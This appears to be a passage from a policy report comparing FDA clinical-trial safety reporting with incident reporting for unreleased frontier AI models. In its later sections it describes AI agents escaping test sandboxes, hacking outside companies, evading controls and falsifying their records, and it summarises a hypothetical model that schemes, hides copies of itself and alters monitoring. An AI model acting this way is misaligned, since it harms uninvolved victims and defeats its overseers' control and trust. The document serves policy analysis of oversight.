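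- *Unexpected* means that the investigator brochure, which tells investigators what is known about the drug, doesn't list the event or lists only a milder or less specific version of it.
- *Suspected* means that some evidence suggests the drug caused the event. The sponsor need not be sure, but it needs more than the fact that the patient was taking the drug at the time.

The sponsor must report within 15 days of determining that the information qualifies, and must also tell every investigator it supplies with the drug. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information. Taking longer to decide whether a reaction qualifies therefore postpones the 15-day deadline but not the seven-day one.

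Sponsors must report some findings even when no trial participant has had a new kind of reaction. They must report results that suggest a significant risk to people, whether the results come from animal tests, laboratory tests, or another study, whoever ran it. They must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction already listed in the brochure. The same 15-day deadline applies. Sponsors must promptly review safety information from any source, including unpublished papers and foreign regulators, rather than wait for complaints.

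Less urgent events go into an annual report. It lists every participant who died and everyone who dropped out in connection with an adverse event, whether or not anyone thought the drug was the cause.

### One case, worked through

Suppose a company is testing a migraine pill whose brochure lists nausea and raised liver enzymes, a common sign of mild liver trouble. On March 3 an investigator tells the company that a participant is in hospital because part of her liver tissue has died.

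The event is serious because she is in hospital. It is unexpected because dead liver tissue is much worse than raised enzymes, a comparison the regulation uses as an example. It is also suspected, since liver injury is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, and a single case of such an event can be enough evidence. If the company reaches this conclusion on March 6, its report is due by March 21. If the investigator or the company thinks she is at immediate risk of death, the company must notify the FDA by March 10.

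Other events in the same trial would come out differently.

| Event | Serious? | Unexpected? | Evidence that the drug caused it? | Expedited report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea for a day | No | No | Probably | No |
| A torn tendon that needs a hospital stay | Yes | Yes | Possibly from one case, because it is rare among such patients | Probably |
| A hospital stay for a severe migraine | Yes | Yes | Not from one case, because these patients have migraines anyway | Only if it happens more often with the drug than without it |
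| Tumours in rats at a dose close to the human one | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, as a significant risk to people |

The migraine row shows why sponsors find causation the hardest of the three tests. Sick people get sicker for many reasons, and a sponsor can rarely tell from one bad outcome whether the drug caused it. The sponsor has to compare large enough groups of patients, which takes time.

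A different rule applies when a trial is designed to measure bad outcomes. If the company were testing whether a heart drug reduces deaths, it would report deaths as the trial plan specifies instead of one by one. But it would still have to send an expedited report if a patient died of a sudden allergic reaction, because that would suggest the drug caused the death.

### Stopping a trial

The FDA can respond to a report with a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can do so if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. During a hold, no new participants may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA permits them to continue for their safety.

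Before pausing a trial, the FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, but it can skip that step when patients face immediate and serious risk. It can order the pause by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The trial can resume only when the FDA agrees. If a sponsor fails to report promptly, the FDA can propose to terminate the investigational new drug application (IND), which would end every trial under it. This may be a worse threat than a fine for a company that needs those trials to get its drug approved.

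In *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, Bernaus and Bournissen (2026) compared the regulators of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and China, and found that all five require sponsors to report suspected reactions in trials that are serious and unexpected within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. EU sponsors also submit an annual safety report, in a format that the FDA has proposed to adopt.

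### The deaths behind the rules

In 1993 doctors at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, tested a hepatitis B drug called fialuridine on 15 patients. For eight weeks the side effects were mild and the virus almost disappeared from the patients' blood. Then the side effects worsened, and in the thirteenth week one patient's liver failed. The doctors told all the patients to stop taking the drug, but six more became severely ill over the next few weeks. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), five patients died and two others probably survived only because they received liver transplants.

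Some patients had also died after earlier trials, but they had other serious illnesses or had taken other drugs, and the investigators attributed the deaths to those causes. Liver enzymes rose in several patients, which would be alarming with most drugs. In hepatitis B, though, enzymes often rise when a treatment is working, so the investigators took the rise as a good sign. The FDA's antiviral division knew of this interpretation and did not object.

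Whether better reporting would have saved anyone is disputed. The FDA formally warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol requirements, while an NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). Writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Wolfe and Reid alleged in *Response to the FDA Task Force Report on Fialuridine* (1993) that the drug company Eli Lilly had withheld a report of a serious reaction. They argued that reporting it would probably have led the FDA to stop the trial early enough to save at least three of the five patients who died. The Institute of Medicine later cleared the companies, according to BioCentury's *Not guilty* (1995).

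The Institute of Medicine also estimated how many deaths to expect among similar patients without the drug and compared this with the deaths known before the last trial began. The evidence of harm was weak, and under some assumptions the drug seemed to protect people. The institute concluded that the extra procedures the FDA wanted would probably not have prevented the trial. This reasoning seems persuasive about the overall death count, but it doesn't show what the FDA would have done with a full account of one suspicious case.

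Animal tests had not predicted the danger either. Peltz and Glenn later showed, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, that specially bred mice with human liver cells reveal the drug's toxicity. Ordinary mice may lack a transporter that carries the drug into the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A duty to report laboratory findings cannot bring a harm to light if the laboratory tests fail to detect it.

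The FDA responded in 1994 by proposing much heavier reporting. Sponsors would have had to send cumulative reports every six months and start by presuming that the drug had caused every bad outcome. The Institute of Medicine warned that this would probably produce a "flood" of reports without making anyone safer. It had already heard of investigators reporting more events because they feared the FDA would later fault them for leaving one out.

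Jesse Gelsinger's death involved a clearer failure of reporting. Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. The FDA concluded that the researchers had not promptly reported serious reactions in earlier participants. The consent form also did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. In January 2000 the agency halted the university institute's gene therapy trials. If the FDA's account is right, the rules already required the reports that might have stopped the trial before Gelsinger took part.

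### Too many reports

After the fialuridine trial, the FDA wanted sponsors to suspect the drug more readily when patients were harmed. In 1997 it told them to report any serious, unexpected case unless they could rule out the drug as the cause, according to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* (2016). Sponsors can rarely rule out the drug when a patient is very sick, and a 2003 proposal to write this standard into the regulations was unpopular.

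FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), which took effect in March 2011, introduced the current test of whether evidence suggests that the drug caused the event. The FDA said that sponsors might have been over-reporting events with little connection to the drug, and that the resulting "noise" could delay its discovery of real dangers. The rule also required expedited reports of some findings that had not needed them before, such as an increased rate of a known serious reaction.

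Five years later, FDA staff checked whether the reports had improved by examining a random sample of 160 that companies had sent to the agency's cancer office in 2015 (Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues, 2016, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*). According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), only 38 described a reaction that was serious, unexpected and suspected. Of those, 16 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, which a sponsor should normally assess across groups. That left 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample.

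The office had received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. If the 14% rate held throughout, about ten of those 70 would have contained anything useful. Jarow and colleagues also found that the number of reports per IND had risen slightly since the new rule, even though the rule was supposed to reduce it.

In *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (Oncology Practice Management, 2017), Meredith Chuk, one of the FDA staff behind the audit, described what was wrong with the uninformative reports. In 54% of them, the brochure or other safety information already listed the reaction, and in half, the sponsor had not said whether it thought the drug was the cause. Chuk's main worry was that these reports make real warnings harder to find. They also take up the time of investigators and the ethics boards that oversee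 trials.

The audit is good evidence of over-reporting in one part of drug regulation, but it sampled only 160 reports, so the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. Cancer patients also suffer many serious events unrelated to a trial drug, so other offices may receive better reports. Gelsinger's case shows that a regulator can receive too many reports and still miss an important one. The audit could not measure how many important reports sponsors had failed to send, because it covered only reports that had arrived.

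Companies have understandable reasons to over-report. Mezher cites those listed in the audit, which are fear of liability, unclear thresholds for grouped data, and rules that differ between countries. A company loses little by sending a useless report, but it may face a lawsuit or lose its clinical trial if it withholds an important one. An FDA official complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. Chuk said that sponsors who had invested in following the 2010 rule had drastically cut the number of reports they sent, which suggests the rule could work but many companies had not adopted it properly.

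Later reforms have tried to make the reporting rules easier to follow. In December 2025 the FDA finalised non-binding guidance for sponsors on what to report and how to compare events across groups (FDA, 2025). Since April 1, 2026, according to the FDA, commercial sponsors have had to submit reports of individual cases as structured data. They used to send PDF files, which the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Structured data should help officials search for patterns, but it won't reduce a company's fear of being sued for not reporting.

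### Who applies the comparison to AI

Proposals to regulate AI like medicine mostly draw on other parts of drug law. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) called for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (2023), for the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on the FDA's example to recommend closer oversight of the largest models, including approval before release.

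California's policymakers were more interested in what happens after release. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, to monitor the effects of AI once people are using it. They thought existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that such reports revealed. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting in much the same way.

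The closest counterpart in drug regulation to a report of an AI incident before release is the IND safety report, which a company sends while it is still testing a drug it may never sell.

### What would transfer

METR objected to treating AI like ordinary consumer products because a frontier model can do damage while only its developer has it. Drug regulation is less open to that objection because companies must report harm from the first trial in people onward, even for drugs they later abandon. A similar rule for AI would cover OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never planned to release.

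The drug rules on laboratory findings would be just as useful for AI. A sponsor with a trial under way must report tumours in rats even if every human participant is well. By contrast, California's law requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of incident, and the EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. Under the drug regulation, a significant finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to make a safety-related change to how it runs the trial, which is a practical way to recognise one. OpenAI made that sort of change in early July when it took an internal service offline and applied fixes.

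Each IND safety report must also identify the sponsor's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the significance of the new reaction in light of them. A similar requirement might have mattered more than any deadline in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had warning signs in May, on June 27 and on July 5, but its leaders did not understand at the time what the agents were doing. If someone had been required to write up the July finding alongside the two earlier ones, the connection would have been harder to miss.

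The deadlines would have helped less. If OpenAI had decided on May 26 that its agents' unauthorised internet access was reportable, a report would have been due by June 10, a month before the main attack. A report on the July 5 finding would have been due by July 20, a week after the attack ended. Fifteen days may be quick enough for a drug that a few dozen people take under medical supervision, but hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face within three days.

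The rule for drug trials that measure deaths as an outcome could also improve on California's exception for tests of deception. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the exception still applies when a model that is supposed to deceive a mock monitoring system disables the real one. The drug rule is clearer because sponsors follow the trial plan when reporting the outcomes they set out to measure, but report an event separately if it goes beyond what the plan anticipated and evidence suggests the drug caused it.

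The regulation explicitly states that a sponsor doesn't admit its drug caused harm by submitting a safety report. AI developers also worry about liability, especially since California sued OpenAI over the break-in. But the FDA staff who audited the cancer office's reports still named liability risks as a barrier to better ones, so a similar disclaimer may not remove that worry.

### What AI lacks

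In the US, a developer doesn't need government permission to train a frontier model, test it or let its own staff use it. The EU requires notice of a large training run, but the notice contains an estimate of the computation, not a plan for safe testing that officials can reject. A state agency may therefore first learn that a model exists when it receives an incident report. Drug companies also have a reason to keep testing no matter what they must report, because they can't sell a drug without trials, whereas an AI developer could test less and release its model anyway.

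The point at which an AI developer would need a permit is also hard to define. Drug law requires one before the first human participant is involved, but not for earlier laboratory work. If a sandbox counts as a laboratory, copying this rule would exempt the stage at which most of the known break-ins of 2026 began. If the permit were instead required before first contact with outside systems, a developer could cross that line by accident, as Anthropic did when a misconfigured test gave its model internet access. The European Commission's comparison with a virus escaping from a laboratory fits this stage better than a clinical trial does, because drugs don't leave the laboratory by themselves.

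The word "unexpected" would be even harder to apply to AI. A drug has a brochure with a finite list of reactions, and its composition stays the same from one patient to the next. A model under development changes from snapshot to snapshot, and people ask it to do almost anything. The closest equivalent to the brochure is a system card, but developers usually publish it at release, too late to establish what staff should have expected during earlier testing or internal use. The EU's pre-release risk report could be a better record of what to expect, but the Code of Practice requires it only when the model goes on the market.

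A written baseline would also create a problem, because any behaviour it listed would count as expected. If a developer wrote that its model "may try to get around network restrictions", a copy of the drug rule would not require it to report each later attempt. The rule treats a reaction as expected only if it was listed with the same severity and specificity, which would help because a break-in at a real company is much worse than an attempt to get online. The duty to report a rising rate of serious reactions would also help, but only if the developer had measured the rate.

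Even a good baseline helps only if people interpret events correctly. The fialuridine investigators took rising liver enzymes as a sign that the drug was working, and an AI team could similarly take a high score on a hacking test as a success when the model got it by leaving the sandbox.

Drug trials also have a known number of participants, who have agreed to take part and whose doctors monitor them. Regulators can calculate how often a reaction occurs and compare that rate with a control group's. AI incidents can harm anyone whose systems the model reaches, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. It is also unclear what to divide the number of incidents by to get a rate, as Anthropic's two very different break-in rates showed.

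AI developers can establish causation more easily than drug companies, though. A doctor can't repeat a patient's illness without the drug to see whether the drug made the difference, but a developer that has kept the model snapshot and the test environment can rerun the task thousands of times. It can also read a step-by-step record of what the model did, although the falsified records in the Hugging Face case show that it can't always trust them. It may be harder to work out whose model was responsible in the first place, when the victim knows only that it has been attacked.

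Drug regulation and AI regulation differ most in what happens after a report. The FDA can halt a trial by telephone. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois provide for fines but give the agencies that receive incident reports no comparable power to stop a test. A court could order a developer to stop, but a lawsuit takes far longer. The closest equivalent is the European AI Office's power to restrict a model, though it may not apply to a model that the developer has never released.

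A hold prevents further exposure to a drug but does not reverse the effects of earlier exposure. Six of the fialuridine patients became severely ill after their doctors had told them to stop taking the drug. Likewise, an order to shut down an AI test could stop agents still running on the developer's machines, but it could not recover model weights that someone had already copied.

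## Why should governments see incidents before public release?

Drug regulators hear about harm during a trial because they already know that the trial exists, but officials often do not know that an unreleased AI model exists. As Kwon and Casper explain, outsiders can learn about a public model because users report problems, researchers analyse it and rivals study it. When only the developer's staff use a model, a government learns of it only if the company chooses to disclose it. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors at the plants, with live access to monitoring data.

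The Hugging Face case is good evidence of the gap, because OpenAI's chronology includes no notice to a government between the first warning signs in May and the attack in July. But the case also weakens the argument, which depends on developers understanding their own models. Developers can report only what someone has noticed, and OpenAI's leaders did not grasp what the agents were doing.

Outsiders sometimes notice problems that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways past non-public safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped the companies strengthen them. Because these discoveries came from direct access rather than from reports, an incident report is most useful when it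 gives officials a reason to ask for access.

### Harm to people outside the company

Checks at release come too late to protect anyone a model harms during testing. Arnold and Llerena stress that OpenAI's models harmed an uninvolved company before OpenAI had finished testing them internally.

Victims need to know about an incident first, but a developer may not know everyone its model has harmed, or may fail to reach them, as happened with one of the three organisations in Anthropic's first cases. A government that knew of the incident could issue a general warning. Ordinary hacking law is a poor substitute for reporting, because the main US statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and it is hard to say whose intention counts when a model acts by itself. A sceptic could object that the damage has been modest so far, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported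 attacks did not expose personal data.

### Time to prepare

An ability that appears in one company's unreleased model may soon appear in its rivals' models, and later in models anyone can download. An early report would then leave time to prepare, provided that someone can act on it. The case of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that governments can. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's hacking skills alarmed national security officials and financial regulators when Anthropic announced it in April. In early June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to harden their networks against AI-powered attacks.

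Early notice could also let officials help defenders get suitable AI models. During the attack on Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading American models kept blocking the company's requests, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. If the US government had known in June that agents were escaping from tests, it could have pressed American developers to give trusted defenders a less restricted model.

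However, officials mostly prepare for what models can do, and tests usually show that better than accidents do. Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's skills without waiting for a break-in, and its first three incidents partly showed that someone had set up a test badly. Still, tests show only what they measure. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it learned only from the incident that about 700 agents would join an attack nobody had ordered.

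### The cost of being candid

Arnold and Llerena argue that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The summer's events fit this claim. The European AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after both volunteered information, and California sued OpenAI after it published a detailed account of its failures.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's incident was also the most serious one known. OpenAI also could not easily have stayed silent, since Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of its servers. A legal duty to report would not stop companies from being penalised for candour. It would force companies to report known incidents they want to hide, but a company that barely checks its logs would still have less to report than one that checks them thoroughly. A law would also have to require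 monitoring to treat the two fairly.

### Models that speed up AI research

The remaining argument is that if companies use their best unreleased models to build better ones, progress inside them could eventually outpace what outsiders can infer from public models. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* illustrates this with a simple calculation. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI systems doing research raise the annual gain to nine times, a normal year's progress would take six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. Better algorithms need no new data centres, so outsiders would also lose one of their usual signs of progress.

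The report uses two scenarios to explain why this matters. In one, a company asks a model to improve AI research, and the model first cuts training costs to a third. Impressed, the developers give it more computing power and independence. When ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, the model learns that it succeeds by quietly getting around them. It then hides copies of itself, alters the monitoring systems and sabotages safety research that might expose it. Researchers call this *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. By the time anyone notices, the company may be unable to regain control.

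In the other scenario, the model obeys the few people who control it. An executive and some trusted researchers keep a sudden advance to themselves and use it to gain economic and then political power, perhaps even to overthrow an elected government. They would not need the many human conspirators that a traditional coup requires, any of whom might refuse or talk.

Evidence since 2025 partly supports the first scenario. METR judged a small rogue deployment plausible, but not one that would be hard to shut down. OpenAI's agents evaded controls and falsified records, though apparently to get better test scores rather than to gain lasting power. There is no public evidence that anyone has attempted the second scenario.

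Even if both scenarios are plausible, incident reports are an awkward way to track acceleration, because a company could speed up enormously without having an incident. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies and outside groups regularly track how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. Only the last is a count of incidents. The possibility of faster research therefore supports periodic reporting more strongly than incident reports.

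### What Apollo Research wanted governments to see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* addresses its recommendations mainly to companies. Before staff start using a highly capable model, the company would test it for scheming and write a system card, a safety case and a policy on who may use the model. An oversight board would share this material with selected government agencies, at least where national security was at stake. In the most serious cases, a specialist government team could veto some of the company's decisions.

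Apollo's report defines an incident as anything that invalidates the safety case or weakens one of its claims, even if nobody is hurt. If a company had claimed that it recorded everything its model did, the hypothetical model that switched off its own logs would have caused an incident. But a company could avoid incidents under this definition by claiming very little, so someone outside the company would have to check that the safety case was specific enough.

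An incident would trigger a "disaster resilience plan" that the company and government had drawn up in advance. The plan would assign responsibilities and list steps to contain the damage. Ideally, a government agency with authority to investigate the cause would hold the plan. In return, companies might get help with physical security or access to energy. This could encourage them to cooperate, but it could also make the agency reluctant to confront a company whose success it had come to depend on.

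### An earlier proposal

A year before Apollo's report, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader exchange of information, in which developers would report on models still in training as well as those in use, and would send different information to different recipients. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind.

| Type of information | Examples | Who would receive it |
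|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Current and planned training runs; training methods; expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results; incidents and near misses; signs of deception or hacking ability | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards | Security standards; monitoring; cases where procedures failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

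Their examples of cybersecurity information include full reports on stolen or leaked weights, with no requirement that anyone be hurt. They also proposed that only developers who contribute information should receive it, which would give companies a reason to join and would prevent others from benefiting without contributing.

The events of July 2026 support telling other developers about incidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three break-ins. If OpenAI had told its competitors in May that agents were getting around network restrictions, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier.

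### Is voluntary disclosure enough?

In a November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no policies on reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had unpublished policies that the institute missed. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents, but the measures it described were for limiting or withdrawing models, not notifying governments.

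Two companies had made narrower promises. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second-level safety standard. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on how dangerous a model is, so a break-in during a test would not necessarily trigger either.

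Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute could not find out how they used the agreement, which in any case covers sharing between companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer review published in July, suggests that companies differ widely in information sharing. The best of nine companies received a B+, while six received a D+ or lower. The grade covers ten indicators, so it is only a rough guide to whether a company would report an incident. The reviewers also accused companies of "moving the goalposts" on earlier safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies that set their own pledges can change them when keeping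 them becomes inconvenient.

Companies' record of telling governments about incidents has been mixed since July. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face case before the public knew, and Anthropic notified each US agency whose website its models had misused. But Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government. It then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. It is unclear whether the agent used an unreleased model, but a company could make the same mistake with one.

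Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. That delay doesn't show whether Google had told a government privately.

GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. None of these routes guarantees that officials will learn of an incident that stays inside a developer's network. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other early warnings, and that overly broad legal triggers for reporting could discourage companies from using them. This is a serious argument about minor events, but the record of disclosure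 is too uneven to rely on voluntary reporting for break-ins and stolen weights.

### What could a government do with a report?

Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. Kolt and colleagues write that a government recipient would need secure systems, technical expertise, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They call these capacities a new "muscle" that governments would have to develop. Cal OES, for example, lacks the authority to order a developer to stop a test.

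When the US federal government has information about a dangerous model, it can act quickly and halt even internal use. Kahn and Forlini report that in June 2026 Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public counterpart of Anthropic's Mythos. The government imposed export controls on both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. But export controls are an imprecise tool for this purpose, and a government that improvises may act too harshly in one case and not at all in the next.

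Around the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released the model widely on July 9 after talks about its safeguards. Two days later, the main attack on Hugging Face began, and Sol was one of the two models involved. The government had focused on the version that customers would use, while the immediate danger was in OpenAI's test environment. A report on the agents' behaviour in May and June could have shifted the talks toward that environment. It is unclear whether OpenAI mentioned the behaviour.

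Even an agency that can't stop a test can warn potential victims, alert other developers to a software flaw, or ask government testers to examine a model. A recipient without the power to punish may sometimes receive franker reports. Bommasani and colleagues describe a confidential reporting system for American aviation that NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a basic design question. An agency like NASA is well suited to collecting lessons from near misses, but if AI agents are still inside another company's servers, the report needs to reach someone who can intervene.

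### Telling a regulator or telling the public

Most of these arguments support telling a government, but not necessarily telling the public everything at the same time. A detailed report might describe an unfixed software flaw or explain how a company watches for theft. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. They also worry that if a company announced it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends giving the public only an outline of how a company governs its internal models.

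*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad requirement in US law to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

Public disclosure has benefits that confidential reporting lacks. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Outside researchers also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents had attacked. A small agency would have struggled to do that work alone.

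A regulator may also need to hear about an incident within hours, while the public can wait until the developer has fixed the flaw and warned the victims. Anthropic did roughly this with the incidents it disclosed in October.

But a delay before public release needs an end date, because officials may misjudge or ignore a report, and they have their own reasons to keep the mistake quiet. If a developer sent California a confidential report about an escaping model and nobody acted, the public might never find out.

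## Would a duty to report discourage testing, and what else speaks against it?

A company can report only the problems it knows about, so a duty to report gives it a reason to look less hard for them. If the effect is strong enough, a government could learn less than it would without the duty, and the company would know less about its own models. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting duties, accept that a badly written duty would reward companies for skipping risk assessments.

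### The disincentive in numbers

Suppose a test costs a developer c and finds a reportable problem with probability p. Finding the problem early is worth B to the developer, which can then fix it before it does damage. Reporting the problem costs R, which includes staff time, bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit. The developer gains from the test, on average, if

p(B − R) > c

Without a duty to report, R is zero. The numbers in this table are illustrative, in arbitrary units, with p = 0.2, B = 50 and c = 4.

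| Situation | Value of testing | Value of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Duty to report, R = 40 | 0.2 × (50 − 40) − 4 = −2 | 0 | No |
| Confidential reports, R = 15 | 0.2 × (50 − 15) − 4 = 3 | 0 | Yes |
| R = 40, with an expected penalty of 5 for not testing | −2 | −5 | Yes |

With these numbers, the developer stops testing once R exceeds 30, but an expected penalty of 5 for skipping the test raises that limit to 55. A fine of 50 would produce this expected penalty if a developer that skipped the test had a one-in-ten chance of paying it. If the chance were one in fifty, the expected penalty would be only 1, and the developer would skip the test because it would lose 1 by skipping and 2 by testing.

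The formula is based on the assumption that the problem already exists and the test only reveals it. That suits a test of whether a model deceives people, but in many of the break-ins of 2026 the test itself gave the model the opportunity to do damage. A developer can make such incidents less likely without giving up the test. Suppose a hacking test is worth 10 to the developer whether or not anything goes wrong, costs 4, and has a 20% chance of causing an incident that costs 40 to report. Its value is 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, so the developer would cancel it. But if spending another 2 on the sandbox cuts the chance of an incident to 5%, the value becomes 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. The developer then runs the test, and does so more safely than without the duty, because the extra spending would otherwise have gained it nothing.

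A duty could do more harm by discouraging developers from searching their own records. No law had required Anthropic to carry out the review in which it found its first three break-ins. If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a developer can avoid it by not looking. Developers also choose how much to monitor. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on how developers should respond to misbehaving models, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training or test runs behind two of its reported cases.

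### Polinsky and Shavell's model

The economists Polinsky and Shavell studied the same trade-off for consumer products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). They modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to cause. If disclosure is voluntary, firms disclose only favourable findings. Customers distrust silent firms somewhat, but they can't tell which ones have unfavourable findings and which have never tested their products.

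Mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to a firm in two ways. A firm that tests can no longer suppress a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test no longer loses customers who suspect it of hiding one. Customers benefit when firms must disclose what they know, but the duty also leads firms to test less, and so know less. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either effect can be larger, so a duty to disclose can leave society better or worse off, and they found no simple rule for predicting which.

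The trade-off remains if firms are liable only for harm caused by their carelessness. If they are liable for all harm, customers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference.

The welfare result applies only loosely to AI incidents. In the economic model, information is useful because it helps customers decide what to buy, but an unreleased AI system has no customers, and Hugging Face was not acting as a customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Voluntary disclosure has an advantage in the model only because firms that test more will more often find that a product is safe and announce it, whereas incident reports are meant to reveal bad news. On the other hand, the model leaves out one benefit of private testing, that a company can quietly fix the problems it finds.

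Polinsky and Shavell also point out that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, it should require disclosure too, because the duty could then do no harm. They assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information it must disclose. The state can do this by subpoena, but it needs a reason to issue one.

### Evidence from other fields

There seems to be no empirical study of whether reporting duties reduce testing by AI developers. California's duty has applied only since January 2026, and outsiders don't know how much the companies tested before then.

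The closest evidence comes from environmental audits, in which a factory checks whether it is breaking pollution law. By the late 1990s, more than 20 US states had passed laws that kept audit results out of court or waived penalties for violations that a factory found and disclosed. These laws made auditing less risky, so they should have led to more audits. A survey of 988 factories by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no such effect. In states with these laws, 78% of factories carried out audits, compared with 80% in states with no law or policy on audits (Stoner and Miller, 1999, *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*). Inspections seemed to matter more, since about 90% of factories said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors did was a very important reason for their audits.

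Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed these laws and paid for the survey, and only 41% of the factories approached took part. But Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, reached a similar conclusion from data on large American companies. The laws had no significant effect on audits, while companies that had faced inspections or a greater threat of liability were more likely to audit. The disincentive may still affect a minority, since the surveyed factories that did no audits gave fear that regulators would use the results against them as the second most important reason. Some research on toxic pollution has also found a benefit from limited protections, though not from sweeping immunity.

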